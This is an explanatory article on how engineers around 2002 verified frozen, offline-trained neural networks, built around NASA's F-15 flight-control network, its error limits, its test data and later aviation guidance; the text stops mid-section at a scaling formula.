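# Black-box verification of off-line trained, frozen neural networks: the state of the art in the early 2000s

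## Neural networks trained in advance and then frozen

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A training procedure compares the function's output with examples of the right answer and alters the weights until the two agree closely enough. In the 1990s and early 2000s, engineers who wanted to use such a network in an aircraft, a spacecraft or a robot usually trained it on the ground before use (*off-line training*) and then fixed its weights permanently, so that the network was *frozen*. They then tested it as a black box, by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs.

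The best documented case is a frozen network that NASA flew on a heavily modified F-15 fighter in 1999. In *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, Mackall, Nelson and Schumann (2002) describe how two NASA research centres intended to check that network and the learning systems planned around it. They call the F-15 network a "pre-trained neural network", meaning that its training was over. Today, a "pre-trained" language model has usually gone through only the first stage of its training.

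### The equation and its weights

The network that Mackall and colleagues use for their mathematics has a single layer of "hidden" units between its inputs and its output. With one output, it comes down to one line:

y = Σᵢ vᵢ tanh(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + c

Here x is the list of inputs, such as speed and altitude. Hidden unit i multiplies each input by a weight (the list wᵢ), adds up the products and a constant bᵢ, and passes the total through the function tanh, an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and flattens out towards −1 and +1. The output y is a sum of the hidden units' outputs, weighted by the constants vᵢ, plus a last constant c. The tanh curve allows a network with enough hidden units to approximate practically any smooth function, whereas the formula would otherwise reduce to a straight-line one. The number of constants grows quickly. A network with four inputs and ten hidden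 units has 61 of them (forty input weights, ten bᵢ, ten vᵢ and c).

Training changes those constants and nothing else. It needs a set of examples, each pairing an input xₖ with a target tₖ. In one line of the F-15 data, the inputs are a speed of Mach 0.2, an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) of −4 degrees and a sideslip of 7.5 degrees, and the target is −0.001758. The training program adds up the squared misses,

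E = Σₖ (y(xₖ) − tₖ)²

and looks for weights that make E small. For the F-15, engineers used the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which repeatedly replaces the current weights W with W − (H + λI)⁻¹g. In this formula g is the slope of E with respect to the weights, H describes how that slope itself changes, and I is the identity matrix. While the number λ is large, the method takes short steps straight downhill, slow but safe. As λ shrinks towards zero it turns into Newton's method, which is very fast near a minimum and can go badly astray elsewhere.

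The network does not learn after training. In deployment, as Mackall and colleagues describe it, the aircraft carries a read-only copy of the weights and computes an output only by evaluating the equation. The F-15 network was also *feed-forward*, meaning that signals ran one way from input to output, with no loops. This matters because a network with loops can retain a trace of earlier inputs even when its weights are fixed. A network that is both frozen and feed-forward computes a fixed function, so the same x produces the same y on every flight, regardless of what happened earlier.

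### The F-15 and its four parts

NASA wanted more from the aircraft than a fixed function. Mackall and colleagues counted at least ten aircraft that had suffered major flight-control failures in the preceding thirty years, with the loss of more than 1,100 lives. A conventional control system relies on the aerodynamics of the intact aircraft, and NASA's project fact sheet, *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), describes such a system as "virtually worthless" after a major failure. The Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to determine how the damaged aircraft behaved and adjust the controls so that the pilot could land it safely. The idea came from McDonnell Aircraft Company, where Urnes, Hoy and colleagues proposed, in *A Neural Based Intelligent Flight Control System*, using neural networks to identify an aircraft's properties and redesign its control settings in flight.

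These properties are *stability derivatives*, which measure how much a force or moment on the aircraft changes when another variable changes. One gives the change in pitching moment, the turning effect that raises or lowers the nose, for each degree of angle of attack. Another gives the change in pitching moment for each degree that the stabilator, the movable tailplane, deflects; engineers often call this second kind "control derivatives". A controller with the wrong values will move a control surface too far or not far enough. The right values vary with speed, altitude and attitude, and manufacturers traditionally kept the aerodynamic data behind them in very large tables built from wind-tunnel tests, calculations and flight recordings.

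A frozen network was first of all a way to compress those tables to fit in a flight computer. *Using Neural Networks for Aerodynamic Parameter Modeling* (Peterson, Bond and colleagues, 1995) reported that McDonnell Douglas had replaced 5.3 megabytes of tables with 103 kilobytes of networks, at acceptable accuracy, and that the networks could run 80 times a second, as fast as the flight control system needed. Training data was easy to generate because the tables supplied the targets. Six inputs with ten values each give a million examples. The methods in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (2002) are for static feed-forward networks that replace lookup tables in a variety of control systems.

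The frozen network on the F-15 took eight inputs: Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip and the positions of four sets of control surfaces. It was a set of small networks, each using three to five of these inputs. Its outputs were the baseline derivatives, the best estimate from wind-tunnel data of how the undamaged aircraft should respond. Its written requirements limited how far those outputs could differ from the wind-tunnel data.

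The second part, *parameter identification*, used an algorithm with no neural network to estimate from sensor readings how the aircraft was actually responding. According to Tech Briefs, engineers traditionally do this after a flight, but the F-15 system needed it during the flight. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) explains that estimates made that quickly are sometimes bad, so each one had to pass a set of confidence tests. The algorithm then subtracted the frozen network's value from the estimate and sent on the difference, with a flag marking whether it was valid.

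An *online learning network*, whose weights keep changing during operation, received those differences. It learned only from the valid ones and stored them by flight condition, so that it could recall a correction when the aircraft returned to a previous speed and altitude. The controller, the last component, compared the aircraft's motion with a model of the desired response to the pilot's inputs and used the derivatives to recompute its feedback settings ten times a second. A safety monitor checked the derivatives before they reached the controller and could disengage the experimental system if the values appeared unreasonable.

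*Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* (Davidson, Bosworth and colleagues, 2003) describes a first stage in which the frozen network ran on live flight data but the aircraft only recorded its outputs. In a later stage, the network fed the controller, and a switch let the pilot return quickly to the conventional system. Those tests ended in April 1999, after 15 flights by FlightGlobal's count. The online network and parameter identification did not fly until the summer of 2003, and then only "open-loop", meaning that the aircraft recorded their corrections without acting on them.

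### Three things called adaptive

Engineers of the period used the word "adaptive" for three quite different arrangements. In 1999 the frozen network and the controller flew without any component that learned on board. At the other extreme, a network learns online. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe such a network in the F-15's second-generation controller. The network trains during flight on the difference between the motion the pilot asked for and the motion the aircraft produced, and it outputs a correction to the control signal. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports tests of that design under an abrupt change in the aircraft's stability.

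The first-generation system with all its parts was a hybrid. Each derivative d was a sum,

d = f(x) + gₜ(x)

where f is the frozen network and gₜ is whatever correction the online network had learned by time t. If parameter identification had nothing valid to offer, the correction stayed at zero and the frozen value went through untouched. For half of the derivatives that was the permanent state of affairs. Williams-Hayes records that the team cut the number estimated in flight from 26 to 13, because the pilot's inputs moved several control surfaces in step and the algorithm had trouble with the correlated positions.

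Mackall and colleagues define adaptive systems as ones that learn about their environment and adjust accordingly, and they include pre-trained networks among them. Yet they write in their test procedures that pre-trained networks "do not adapt". The most charitable reading is that the controller using the network adapts. As the aircraft climbs or accelerates, the network returns new derivatives and the controller changes its settings to match. In gain scheduling, an older and similar technique, engineers work out control settings on the ground for a list of flight conditions, and the computer picks the set that fits. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, credit gain scheduling with "partial adaptive capability".

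The frozen network adapts only partially, because damage is not among its eight inputs. If part of the tail breaks off, the network will still return the derivatives of an intact F-15 for whatever speed, altitude and surface positions it receives. Sheldon and Mili (2004), in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, use "adaptive" more clearly, reserving it for online learning systems, whose function changes over time.

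A second confusion in the 2002 report is more serious because it affects the argument about testing. Mackall and colleagues describe online learning networks as learning "without a teacher", and they say that the weights of an unsupervised network are not fixed. But learning is *supervised* if each example has a target and *unsupervised* if none does, while a network is *online* or *frozen* depending on whether its weights change in use. An engineer can train a network without targets and then freeze it. An online network can also have targets, as the F-15's did. Some of its internal learning rules came from unsupervised methods, but parameter identification supplied the correction to learn. The report's list of terms keeps the two distinctions separate, but the later text merges them.

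Sarle (1997), in *Neural Network FAQ, part 2 of 7*, a reference posted monthly to an internet newsgroup, defines on-line learning as discarding each example after using it once, and off-line learning as keeping the examples and reusing them at will. He found the field's terminology very inconsistent and had little hope that his definitions would fix it. Because they describe only how training handles data, a network trained on-line in this sense could still be frozen before deployment. For testing, what matters is whether the weights can still change once the system is in use.

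### What there was to check

*Verification* is checking that a system meets its written specification, while *validation* is checking that it does what its users need in its real setting. Mackall and colleagues give the usual slogans, "Build the Product Right" for verification and "Build the Right Product" for validation.

The F-15 project showed by accident that a network can reproduce its training data faithfully and still be wrong about the aircraft. According to Williams-Hayes, the team had trained the frozen network on data for the aircraft with square engine nozzles, but the aircraft that flew had round ones. Nobody realised this until after the 1999 flights, and by then pilots had already experienced degraded handling in pitch. When the project resumed in 2001, the team left the error in place to see whether the learning components could find it. In 2003 they found a discrepancy. The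 in-flight estimate changed the derivative of pitching moment with respect to angle of attack by more than 50 percent of its baseline value, and simulations that included the in-flight corrections matched the real aircraft better than simulations without them.

Engineers can carry out either check by testing. In *black-box* testing, they pick inputs from the requirements and judge only the outputs. In *white-box* testing, they pick tests from the program's internal structure, for instance to run every path through the code. Both need an *oracle*, a source of correct outputs to compare with the program's, and many programs lack a good one. The F-15 network had an unusually convenient oracle, since the aerodynamic data and the simulation built on them could give a target for almost any input. But as the nozzle mistake shows, a network trained on the wrong database can pass every test that takes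 its answers from the same database.

Freezing a network removed a large difficulty in verifying it. Mackall and colleagues considered a pre-trained network easier to verify because its weights are fixed, so an engineer can work out the expected output beforehand, within an acceptable margin, and compare it with the actual output. A result obtained on the ground for a given input also holds for that input in flight. An online network keeps learning, so its function may change after testing. This conflicts with DO-178B, the standard guidance for airborne software at the time, which, as Jacklin and colleagues point out, required software in service to behave as it had during testing. Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004), in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, argued that traditional testing and proof cannot certify such systems at all, because these methods rest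 on assumptions that online learning violates.

Jacklin and colleagues attribute this to varying starting states rather than randomness, although NASA's fact sheet does speak of "non-deterministic" neural net software. Learning software, they note, behaves identically if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. In flight it will not get the same start twice, because a pilot may switch the learning on, or the computer may reboot, at any moment. Engineers therefore have to show that the learning settles on a good answer from any starting state, does so within seconds, and does not destabilise the aircraft on the way. A frozen network has finished learning before anyone tests it, so engineers do not have to show any of this for flight. It remains hard to show for networks that keep learning, and two decades later Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues were still working out a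 test process for such programs in *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*.

In an appendix to the 2002 report, Schumann wrote that engineers had no standard methods for verifying and validating even pre-trained networks.

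## Why engineers tested these networks from the outside

In 2002 ordinary software had many standards. Civil aviation used DO-178B, which RTCA, an association of American government and industry bodies, had last revised in 1992. Under DO-178B, developers wrote requirements, traced every piece of code to one of them, and derived tests from them. They then measured how much of the program the tests had exercised. The measure was stricter for software whose failure could do more harm. At the lowest level that required a measure, the tests had to execute every statement. At the next level, they also had to take every decision both ways. For software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, they had to show that each condition inside a decision could change the outcome on its own, which is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). So although engineers chose tests from the outside,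 they needed to see the code to judge whether they had run enough of them.

NASA had its own guidebook for safety-critical software and also used IEEE/EIA 12207, a general standard for the software life cycle. Mackall and colleagues based their verification plan on 12207, with separate checks on everything from the contract to the documentation. Code had to be testable and traceable to the design and the requirements. For any manned mission, and any programme costing more than $100 million, NASA's draft rules added a second round of checks by an organisation that had neither developed nor bought the software. The F-15 network flew under lighter rules, as "Class B" software for experimental vehicles.

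Some of the software around that network suited these methods well. Before an input reached the network, ordinary code forced it into the range that the training data covered. One rule capped the angle of attack at 20 degrees if the Mach number was at most 0.85 or the altitude was at least 25,000 feet, and at 14 degrees otherwise. MC/DC needs three tests of that "or". Given an angle of attack of 25 degrees, the code should return 20 for Mach 0.6 at 10,000 feet, 20 for Mach 1.2 at 30,000 feet, and 14 for Mach 1.2 at 10,000 feet. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the code would return 14 all three times and fail two of the tests. The expected result of every test follows from the requirement, and a failed test shows which line is wrong.

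### The argument for black-box testing

The case for treating the network itself differently is scattered over several documents of the period. Put together, it goes like this:

1. The network's behaviour lies in its weights and not in the branches of a program.
2. No weight traces to a requirement.
3. A single input can run all the code that evaluates the network, so covering the code says almost nothing about the behaviour.
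4. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input.
5. Engineers should therefore choose inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers.

A network's behaviour lies in its weights because the software that runs it is the same in every application and only the parameters are specific to the problem, as Paven (1996) explains in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a thesis that the ship-classification company Lloyd's Register commissioned from Aston University. If an engineer loads different weights into the F-15 software, it will compute a different derivative without any change to the code. Some of the code packaged with the network, however, is ordinary branching logic. The angle-of-attack rule is a branch, and so is "clipping", which Mackall and colleagues describe as resetting an out-of-range output to the edge of its permitted range. An engineer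 who treated the whole package as one black box would give up code-based testing for the parts where it worked.

No single weight in a trained network can be traced to a particular requirement. Mackall and colleagues observe, in explaining why training can be slow, that changing one weight may alter the network's response over the entire input space. An engineer who finds a bad output at Mach 0.9 therefore can't fix it by correcting a weight that affects only that speed. As a group, however, the weights can be traced to requirements and training data. The requirements for the F-15 network called for 34 training sets of roughly 500 to 100,000 records each, and limited the error in any derivative to 15 percent at most and 5 percent on average. Because the network was a collection of small ones, an engineer could follow a derivative from its error limit to the small network that computed it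 and then to the data that trained it. Paven wanted the documentation to record the learning rate, the stopping rule and the random starting weights as well, so that anyone could repeat the training and get exactly the same network.

The tools of the time were poorly suited to this kind of tracing. Mackall and colleagues considered looking at graphs an excellent way to verify network code, but they warned that a typical requirements-tracking tool might be unable to store a graph as proof, and that a project might have to keep a copy of the viewing program with the graph file.

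The point about code coverage follows from the network's equation. To evaluate it, a program loops over the hidden units and, for each one, over the inputs. Neither loop depends on the input values, so one call executes every statement and later calls follow the same path. The F-15 software used a digital approximation to the tanh curve, which may have added a branch or two, but a handful of tests would cover those. If someone set every weight to zero, coverage would still be 100 percent, even though the network would return zero for every flight condition.

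Coverage can miss faults in the code as well. In his appendix to the 2002 report, Schumann lists rounding errors, inaccurate library functions (including tanh itself) and inconsistent units. His example of inconsistent units is Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft NASA lost in 1999 after one program supplied figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. Every statement in such a program can run without raising an error. To find the fault, testers have to compare the output with values known to be correct, which is a point in favour of testing from the outside.

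Not everyone accepted that frozen networks were repeatable. In *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, a NASA-sponsored study that planned the verification of a neural flight controller for the same F-15, Broderick (1997) called such software "partially non-deterministic" on the ground that there is usually some uncertainty about which output a given input will produce. With frozen weights, that uncertainty is only in the engineer's knowledge, since the engineer may not know the output for a new input until the program runs.

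Repeatability depends on running the same software with the same arithmetic. The F-15 network existed in Ada, in C for two kinds of operating system, in Matlab and in Simulink, and the aircraft's processor was a Motorola 88000. Passing a test in Matlab was evidence about the flight version only if the two versions agreed. Mackall and colleagues therefore asked engineers to verify that loading the weights did not alter them, and that a new implementation matched the earlier ones.

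Even with these qualifications, the premises do not fully support the conclusion. Code structure is a poor guide to whether engineers have tested a network enough, and comparing outputs is necessary, but it does not follow that comparing outputs is sufficient or that there is nothing else to examine. An engineer can also study the training data, the training run and the function itself, for example by calculating a limit on how fast the function's output can change. Paven begins by rejecting the idea that a network is the compact black box it first appears to be.

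Giving up structural testing also left engineers without a way to decide when to stop testing, a drawback missing from the argument. Under DO-178B, they could use structural coverage to decide. A frozen network reaches full coverage on the first test, and black-box testing provides no equivalent measure.

### Checking the code and checking what the network learned

Mackall and colleagues write that NASA had found a way to divide network code into modules, so engineers could apply white-box testing as well to networks they had once seen as black boxes. They could test each module alone and then as part of the whole, and could record internal values during a test. They were to check every path through the code, how the interfaces worked bit by bit, and the size and timing of critical elements.

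Five years earlier, Broderick had ruled this out: "White box testing is not applicable for a neural network." Broderick reasoned that the software supplies only a structure and some threshold formulas, and that there is nothing to test until training has finished.

The two positions are compatible because Mackall and colleagues are discussing the code, while Broderick was thinking of the learned function. Mackall and colleagues state that code verification covers "the NN software rather than the training of the NN". A white-box test of a module can show that the program evaluates its equation correctly, whatever its weights, but not that the weights are good. Broderick was right about the learned function, but the code can also be wrong, and a programmer can check a loop or an interface before the network is trained.

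The F-15's nozzle mistake came from the training data and was entirely in what the network had learned. No line of code was at fault, so white-box tests of the kind NASA proposed could all have passed.

Modular code lets an engineer record a hidden unit's output, such as 0.83 at Mach 0.9, but no requirement specifies what that output should be. With conventional software, an engineer can usually say what an intermediate result is for, and so whether it is wrong. Engineers have no such basis for judging a hidden unit's output, which is the main obstacle to white-box testing of a trained network.

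Paven drew the distinction more clearly than either NASA document, giving one set of rules for the correctness of the implementation and another for compliance with the specification, and warning that the first does not guarantee the second. The thesis also counts the training software as part of the implementation. An error in the program that prepares the data or adjusts the weights affects the network that flies, even though the program itself does not fly, and after training the resulting weights look like any others. Paven considered conventional verification methods perfectly adequate for such programs.

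### Proposals from the 1990s

Since a network's weights come from its training data, several earlier authors had looked for faults in that data. Broderick takes three such faults from work that Peterson published in 1993. Outliers are points far from the rest. Influential subsets are small groups of points that affect the result disproportionately. Collinearities arise when one input is a combination of others. If altitude always rose with speed in the training data, for example, a network could not learn which of the two had changed the derivative. Statisticians had long looked for the same faults when fitting straight lines. Broderick was concerned that they would distort any statistics computed afterwards, including those from the tests.

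Lloyd's Register wanted Paven to write guidelines for its assessors, who knew about software but not about neural networks. The thesis covers feed-forward networks trained on examples, mainly those that model a system inside a conventional controller, as the F-15 network did. Networks that act as the controller raised too many unsolved problems for the time available. The thesis advises developers to try a simple linear model first and use a network only if that fails. They should train repeatedly from different random starting weights, because training can get stuck in a poor solution, and check their assumptions about noise in the data. If the network reports error bars (ranges within which the true values should lie) that extend two standard deviations on either side of its predictions, about 95 percent of the true values should fall inside them.

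Paven concluded that any assessment of a network is "necessarily statistical in nature", but did not treat this as a defect, because engineers already argued for a system's safety in terms of its probability of failure.

The following year, in a second thesis under the same title and for the same sponsor, Fischer (1997), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, tried to calculate that probability. Suppose that a system fails whenever some quantity t exceeds a limit t_f. The probability of failure is then

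P = ∫ P(t > t_f | x) p(x) dx

where p(x) describes how often each input x occurs, and P(t > t_f | x) is the chance that the true value lies beyond the limit when the input is x. The network supplies the second of these through its prediction and error bars. An integral over many inputs is too slow to compute on a grid, so Fischer proposed the Monte Carlo method, which evaluates the expression at randomly chosen points and averages the results. The outcome is a single failure rate, which an assessor can compare with the level that a safety standard demands. Fischer thought it better founded than the estimates people made for traditional software.

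That is hard to accept for the strictest levels. In the draft standard that Fischer used, the highest level allowed fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands. A figure that small depends on the far tail of the error distribution, which Fischer assumed was a bell curve. The estimate of p(x) also comes from a model fitted to data. Fischer acknowledges that all the methods for computing error bars assume training data of perfect quality, and relies on finding and repairing bad data beforehand. If the F-15 team had applied the formula to the square-nozzle data, it could have produced a reassuringly low failure rate even though no such aircraft existed.

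Broderick went through NASA's verification procedure phase by phase to see what would still apply to a neural network. Black-box testing carried over almost unchanged. Code inspection became less effective, and training the network and evaluating the result replaced unit testing. The verification matrix, a table that links each requirement to its tests, would "not be applicable", because engineers cannot divide a network into parts that have their own requirements. Yet a few pages later, in the plan for the F-15, Broderick calls for a verification matrix that covers both the network and the surrounding avionics.

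A requirements matrix can list requirements for the network as a whole, such as a limit on its error, even if it doesn't cover the network's internal workings. Broderick suggested judging a network against constraints and goals as well as requirements, since nobody could specify its output exactly in advance. The F-15's frozen network was an easy case because aerodynamic tables gave the right answers, but engineers had no such tables for networks that recognised faults or read handwriting.

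### The state of the art around 2002

None of these proposals had become a standard method by the time Schumann wrote his appendix. He offered his own list of numerical checks as starting points for developing a procedure "rather than to solve existing problems". Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, reviewed the research then in progress and came to a similar view. They described testing a network on data similar to its training data as one of the few methods for checking that it had learned properly. They considered this adequate in most cases, but not for complex systems on which safety or a mission depended. Several experimental approaches were beginning to emerge, but none had become dominant.

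Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, made the stronger claim that there was a "complete absence of analytical certification methods". They said that when engineers used networks in safety-critical applications at all, the networks typically only gave advice. "Complete" is a little too strong, because engineers were already developing mathematical checks for networks that replaced lookup tables. The F-15 network had also done more than advise, though only on a research aircraft.

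NASA had the same difficulty with other kinds of artificial intelligence. In *Survey of NASA V&V Processes/Methods*, Pecheur and Nelson (2002) found that the agency had used advanced software, by which they meant mainly programs that reason from a model of the spacecraft, mostly on experimental missions. They attributed this to the difficulty of verifying it adequately under NASA's standards and the guidelines for airborne software. They were not writing about neural networks, so unreadable weights cannot have been the only cause.

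Pecheur (2000), in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, argued that running through chosen scenarios is very inefficient for software that makes its own decisions on board, because the number of possible situations is so large. Pecheur preferred model checking, in which a program systematically explores the states that a model of the system can reach. This objection to scenario testing applies less to the F-15's frozen networks, which had few inputs and no memory, so a test program could work through a fine grid of flight conditions for each one. It applies much more to the controller and aircraft that used the networks' outputs, because their behavior depends on what has already happened.

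### Neuron coverage and present aviation guidance

In 2017, *DeepXplore*, by Pei, Cao and colleagues, returned to the idea of using structure to decide when to stop testing, now for far larger networks. It proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that at least one test drives above a chosen threshold. It also confirmed the old complaint about code coverage, because ten randomly chosen inputs executed all the code of the networks studied but activated at most about a third of their units.

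Neuron coverage distinguishes between sets of tests that have the same code coverage, but higher neuron coverage does not necessarily mean that the tests find more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests specifically to raise neuron coverage. As coverage rose, the tests exposed fewer failures, the inputs looked less natural, and the networks' outputs were concentrated in fewer categories. One would expect this if no requirement applies to individual units. Nobody can say what a test exercises by driving a unit above a threshold, and an input can activate many units without resembling anything the network will encounter in use.

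Aviation regulators have returned to examining the data and the training process instead. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a series of concept papers, the second issue of which, from March 2024, covers machine learning that advises or works with a human crew. In it, EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", which includes requirements for the data, records of how they trained and selected the model, and tests on data kept apart from training. The software that runs the finished model must still pass the conventional checks under DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011. EASA thus treats the code and the learned function as needing different evidence, much as Paven did in 1996.

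EASA's paper does not cover systems that go on learning in service. When SAE and EUROCAE, American and European bodies that write aviation standards, began work on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983/ED-324), they also restricted its first version to models that developers train offline and then freeze. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety likewise separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change.

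## Testing a frozen network on data it was not trained on

A network with enough weights can match its training examples almost perfectly and still give poor answers for inputs between them. This is *overfitting*, and engineers cannot detect it from the training error alone, because training reduces that error whether or not the network overfits. They therefore tested a frozen network on a *held-out test set*, examples with known answers that they had kept out of training. Mackall and colleagues expected the errors on the two sets to be comparable. Much larger errors on the test set would mean that the network had fitted its training examples without learning the underlying function.

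### The acceptance test

The work starts before training, when engineers write down the network's inputs and their ranges, its outputs, and the largest error the rest of the system can tolerate. The sample specification for the F-15 network covers altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to 1.6. It excludes landing and thrust vectoring, in which the engine nozzles swivel to help steer the aircraft. It also limits the network to 512 kilobytes of permanent memory and sets a rate of about 40 runs a second.

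The NASA report mentions 26 coefficients in one place and 44 outputs in another. The 26 are the stability and control derivatives that an appendix lists by name, such as the change in yawing moment with rudder deflection. The network's parts are small networks that produce 44 values in total. Judging by the specification's lists of inputs, there were 34 of these small networks, which matches the 34 training sets. Mackall and colleagues do not explain how the 44 values relate to the 26 derivatives. Some of the values are probably components that other software combined. The report's example of training data is for an output labelled CZ2, which is zero whenever the sideslip is zero and has no obvious counterpart among the 26 derivatives, so it may be a correction for sideslip.

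The training sets contain from about 500 to 100,000 records, which is roughly what regular grids produce for three to five inputs. Eight values for each of three inputs make 512 combinations, and ten values for each of five inputs make 100,000. Engineers train the network on increasingly complex sets until the error is as small as they can get it with as few weights as possible. As they train, they watch how the error falls, in case training has settled in a *local minimum*, a set of weights that is better than all its neighbours but worse than the best one. They then freeze the weights and use them for every later test and for flight.

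The F-15 specification required a held-out test set that covered the whole range of each input. In 1995, Peterson and colleagues had asked for a stricter test set, with the same coverage of flight conditions as the training set, at least the same density, and completely different input points. The stricter wording matters because a test set can cover the range of each input and still miss most combinations of inputs. For example, with five inputs, fifty tests that vary one input at a time through ten values cover every range, but a full grid has 100,000 points.

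For each output, engineers then compare the largest and average errors with the limits in the specification. Finally, they check that the weights were loaded correctly into the flight computer. One way is to run the same test set on the flight version and compare its outputs with those from the training computer. The two sets of outputs should differ by no more than rounding error.

### What the error limits allowed

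The F-15 specification states its accuracy limits twice, in slightly different terms. The first version allows a maximum error of about 15 percent of the variable's range and a root-mean-square (rms) error of about 5 percent. If R is the difference between the largest and smallest correct values, t is the correct value and y is the network's output, these are

maximum error = max |y − t| / R

rms error = √(mean of (y − t)²) / R

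The second version gives limits of 15 percent for the maximum error and 5 percent for the "average error", but does not define what they are percentages of. An rms error differs from an average error because squaring gives large errors more weight. Suppose a network is exactly right on 80 of 100 tests and wrong by 15 percent on the other 20. Its average error is 3 percent, which is within the 5 percent limit, but its rms error is 6.7 percent, which exceeds it.

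Setting the error limit as a share of the range makes sense for a quantity that passes through zero, where a percentage of the value itself would be useless, but the resulting limit can be generous. The CZ2 values in the report's sample of training data run from −0.007087 to 0.007335, a range of 0.0144, and 15 percent of that is about 0.0022. At Mach 0.2, an angle of attack of −4 degrees and a sideslip of 7.5 degrees, the correct value is −0.001758. A network could return +0.0004 there, with the wrong sign, and still meet the limit. The range over all flight conditions may be wider than in the sample, and the limit would then allow even larger errors.

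Peterson and colleagues wanted engineers to focus on the maximum error, since the pilot needs excellent control wherever the aircraft flies. An average over a large test set can hide a region where the network performs poorly. If the network is wrong by 14 percent on 1,000 of 100,000 records, all close to the speed of sound, those errors add only 0.14 percentage points to the average and still fall within the limit on the maximum. Yet Mackall and colleagues single out speeds around Mach 1 as needing greater accuracy, because the controller's settings can change rapidly there.

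Using one limit for every derivative was a simplification. *An Examination of Aircraft Aerodynamic Estimation Using Neural Networks* worked out accuracy criteria for the same F-15 database and concluded that a network had to be within 3.77, 15 or 50 percent of the correct value, depending on how important the derivative was and how sensitive the system was to it. If these percentages have the same base as those in the specification, a limit of 15 percent is about four times too loose for the derivatives with the strictest criterion.

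Derivatives are also harder to learn than the forces and moments themselves, because a small error in a curve can be a large error in its slope. If a network's curve for pitching moment is accurate except for a ripple 0.001 high that repeats every tenth of a degree, the moment is never wrong by more than 0.001, but its slope can be wrong by more than 0.06 per degree. The 1995 design produced forces, moments and derivatives, and Peterson and colleagues found high accuracy on all the derivatives to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. They concluded that they had to train the network directly on the correct derivatives.

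### Where the correct answers came from

Mackall and colleagues print some rows of the training and test data for CZ2, and these show that the test compared the network with values interpolated from the training targets. At Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees, the training data has a target of 0.000371 for a sideslip of 2 degrees and 0.00093 for 5 degrees. The test data has a sideslip of 3.5 degrees, halfway between them, and its "correct" value is 0.00065, the rounded average of the two training targets.

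Other rows give the same result. The test rows at an angle of attack of −3 degrees also lie halfway between training rows at −4 and −2 degrees, so the calculation averages four neighbours for those rows.

| Angle of attack | Sideslip | "Correct" value in the test data | Average of the neighbouring training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4° | 3.5° | 0.00065 | 0.00065 |
| −4° | 6.25° | −0.000415 | −0.000414 |
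| −4° | 8.75° | −0.003103 | −0.003102 |
| −4° | 13.75° | −0.00643 | −0.006427 |
| −3° | 3.5° | 0.001006 | 0.00101 |
| −3° | 8.75° | −0.00044 | −0.000428 |
| −3° | 13.75° | −0.000193 | −0.00017 |

The largest difference in the table is 0.000023, less than 0.2 percent of the range. Mackall and colleagues do not describe this averaging. They say only that a detailed simulation of the aircraft gave them extensive training and test sets. But a simulation that interpolates linearly between entries in aerodynamic tables would produce exactly this pattern.

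Some of the training rows also look interpolated. The target of −0.001758 at 7.5 degrees of sideslip is the average of the targets at 5 and 10 degrees, and the rows at 2 and 12.5 degrees also fall on straight lines between their neighbours. So the original data probably had one value for every 5 degrees of sideslip. If so, all the values in between, in both sets, were linearly interpolated.

The held-out test could still find a real fault, because an overfitted network would wobble between its training points and miss the halfway values. Agreement with the table was also a written requirement. But if the real aircraft's CZ2 had a bump between 5 and 10 degrees of sideslip, neither the training set nor the test set would contain it, and a network without the bump would pass. The test could also count an improvement as an error. The table's line turns sharply at 5 degrees, where CZ2 stops rising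 and starts to fall. A network of smooth tanh curves will tend to round off that corner, which may bring it closer to the aircraft.

Nearly half of the printed test rows have a sideslip of more than 10 degrees. In flight, the software reduced any sideslip above 10 degrees to 10 before passing it to the network. The average error would therefore include results for inputs that the network would never receive in flight.

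The square-nozzle mistake was the same problem on a larger scale. After the 1999 flights, FlightGlobal quoted NASA as saying the system "operated extremely well" overall but "overshot a bit" in pitch, and some pilots called it "a bit sloppy". If the nozzle data caused this, no comparison with the tables could have predicted it.

Peterson and colleagues had expected flight tests to provide the primary validation. The aircraft would record the network's outputs, as it did in the first stage of the F-15 flights, and engineers on the ground would compare them with predicted results. This comparison is a good test of whether the network works with real sensors, but it can't reveal errors in the aerodynamic data if the predictions come from the same tables used to train the network. The F-15 team needed independent values for comparison and eventually got them from parameter identification.

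### A network that passed without learning

Engineers can also misjudge a network before they test it on held-out data. In his appendix to the report by Mackall and colleagues, Schumann describes training a network with a program's default settings, which stopped training once the sum of squared errors fell below 0.001. The program reported success after only 100 iterations, although the network had learned almost nothing. Its target values were so small that the error was already below the threshold.

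For example, a network that returns zero for every input has a sum of squared errors of 0.000225 on the 15 training rows of the CZ2 sample in the report. This is less than a quarter of the threshold, so the program would classify the network as trained. With 500 rows of similar values, the sum would be about 0.0075 and training would continue. Whether the network passes therefore depends partly on the number of examples, which has nothing to do with its accuracy.

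The zero network would have failed the F-15's own error limits, because those limits were relative to the range. On those 15 rows, the network's largest error is 51 percent of the range and its rms error is 27 percent. The danger was that someone would treat the training program's message as the test result.

*Scaling* removes the problem at its source. Before training, engineers convert each variable to a standard size. Schumann describes two common ways of doing so:

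x′ = (x − smallest value) / (largest value − smallest value)

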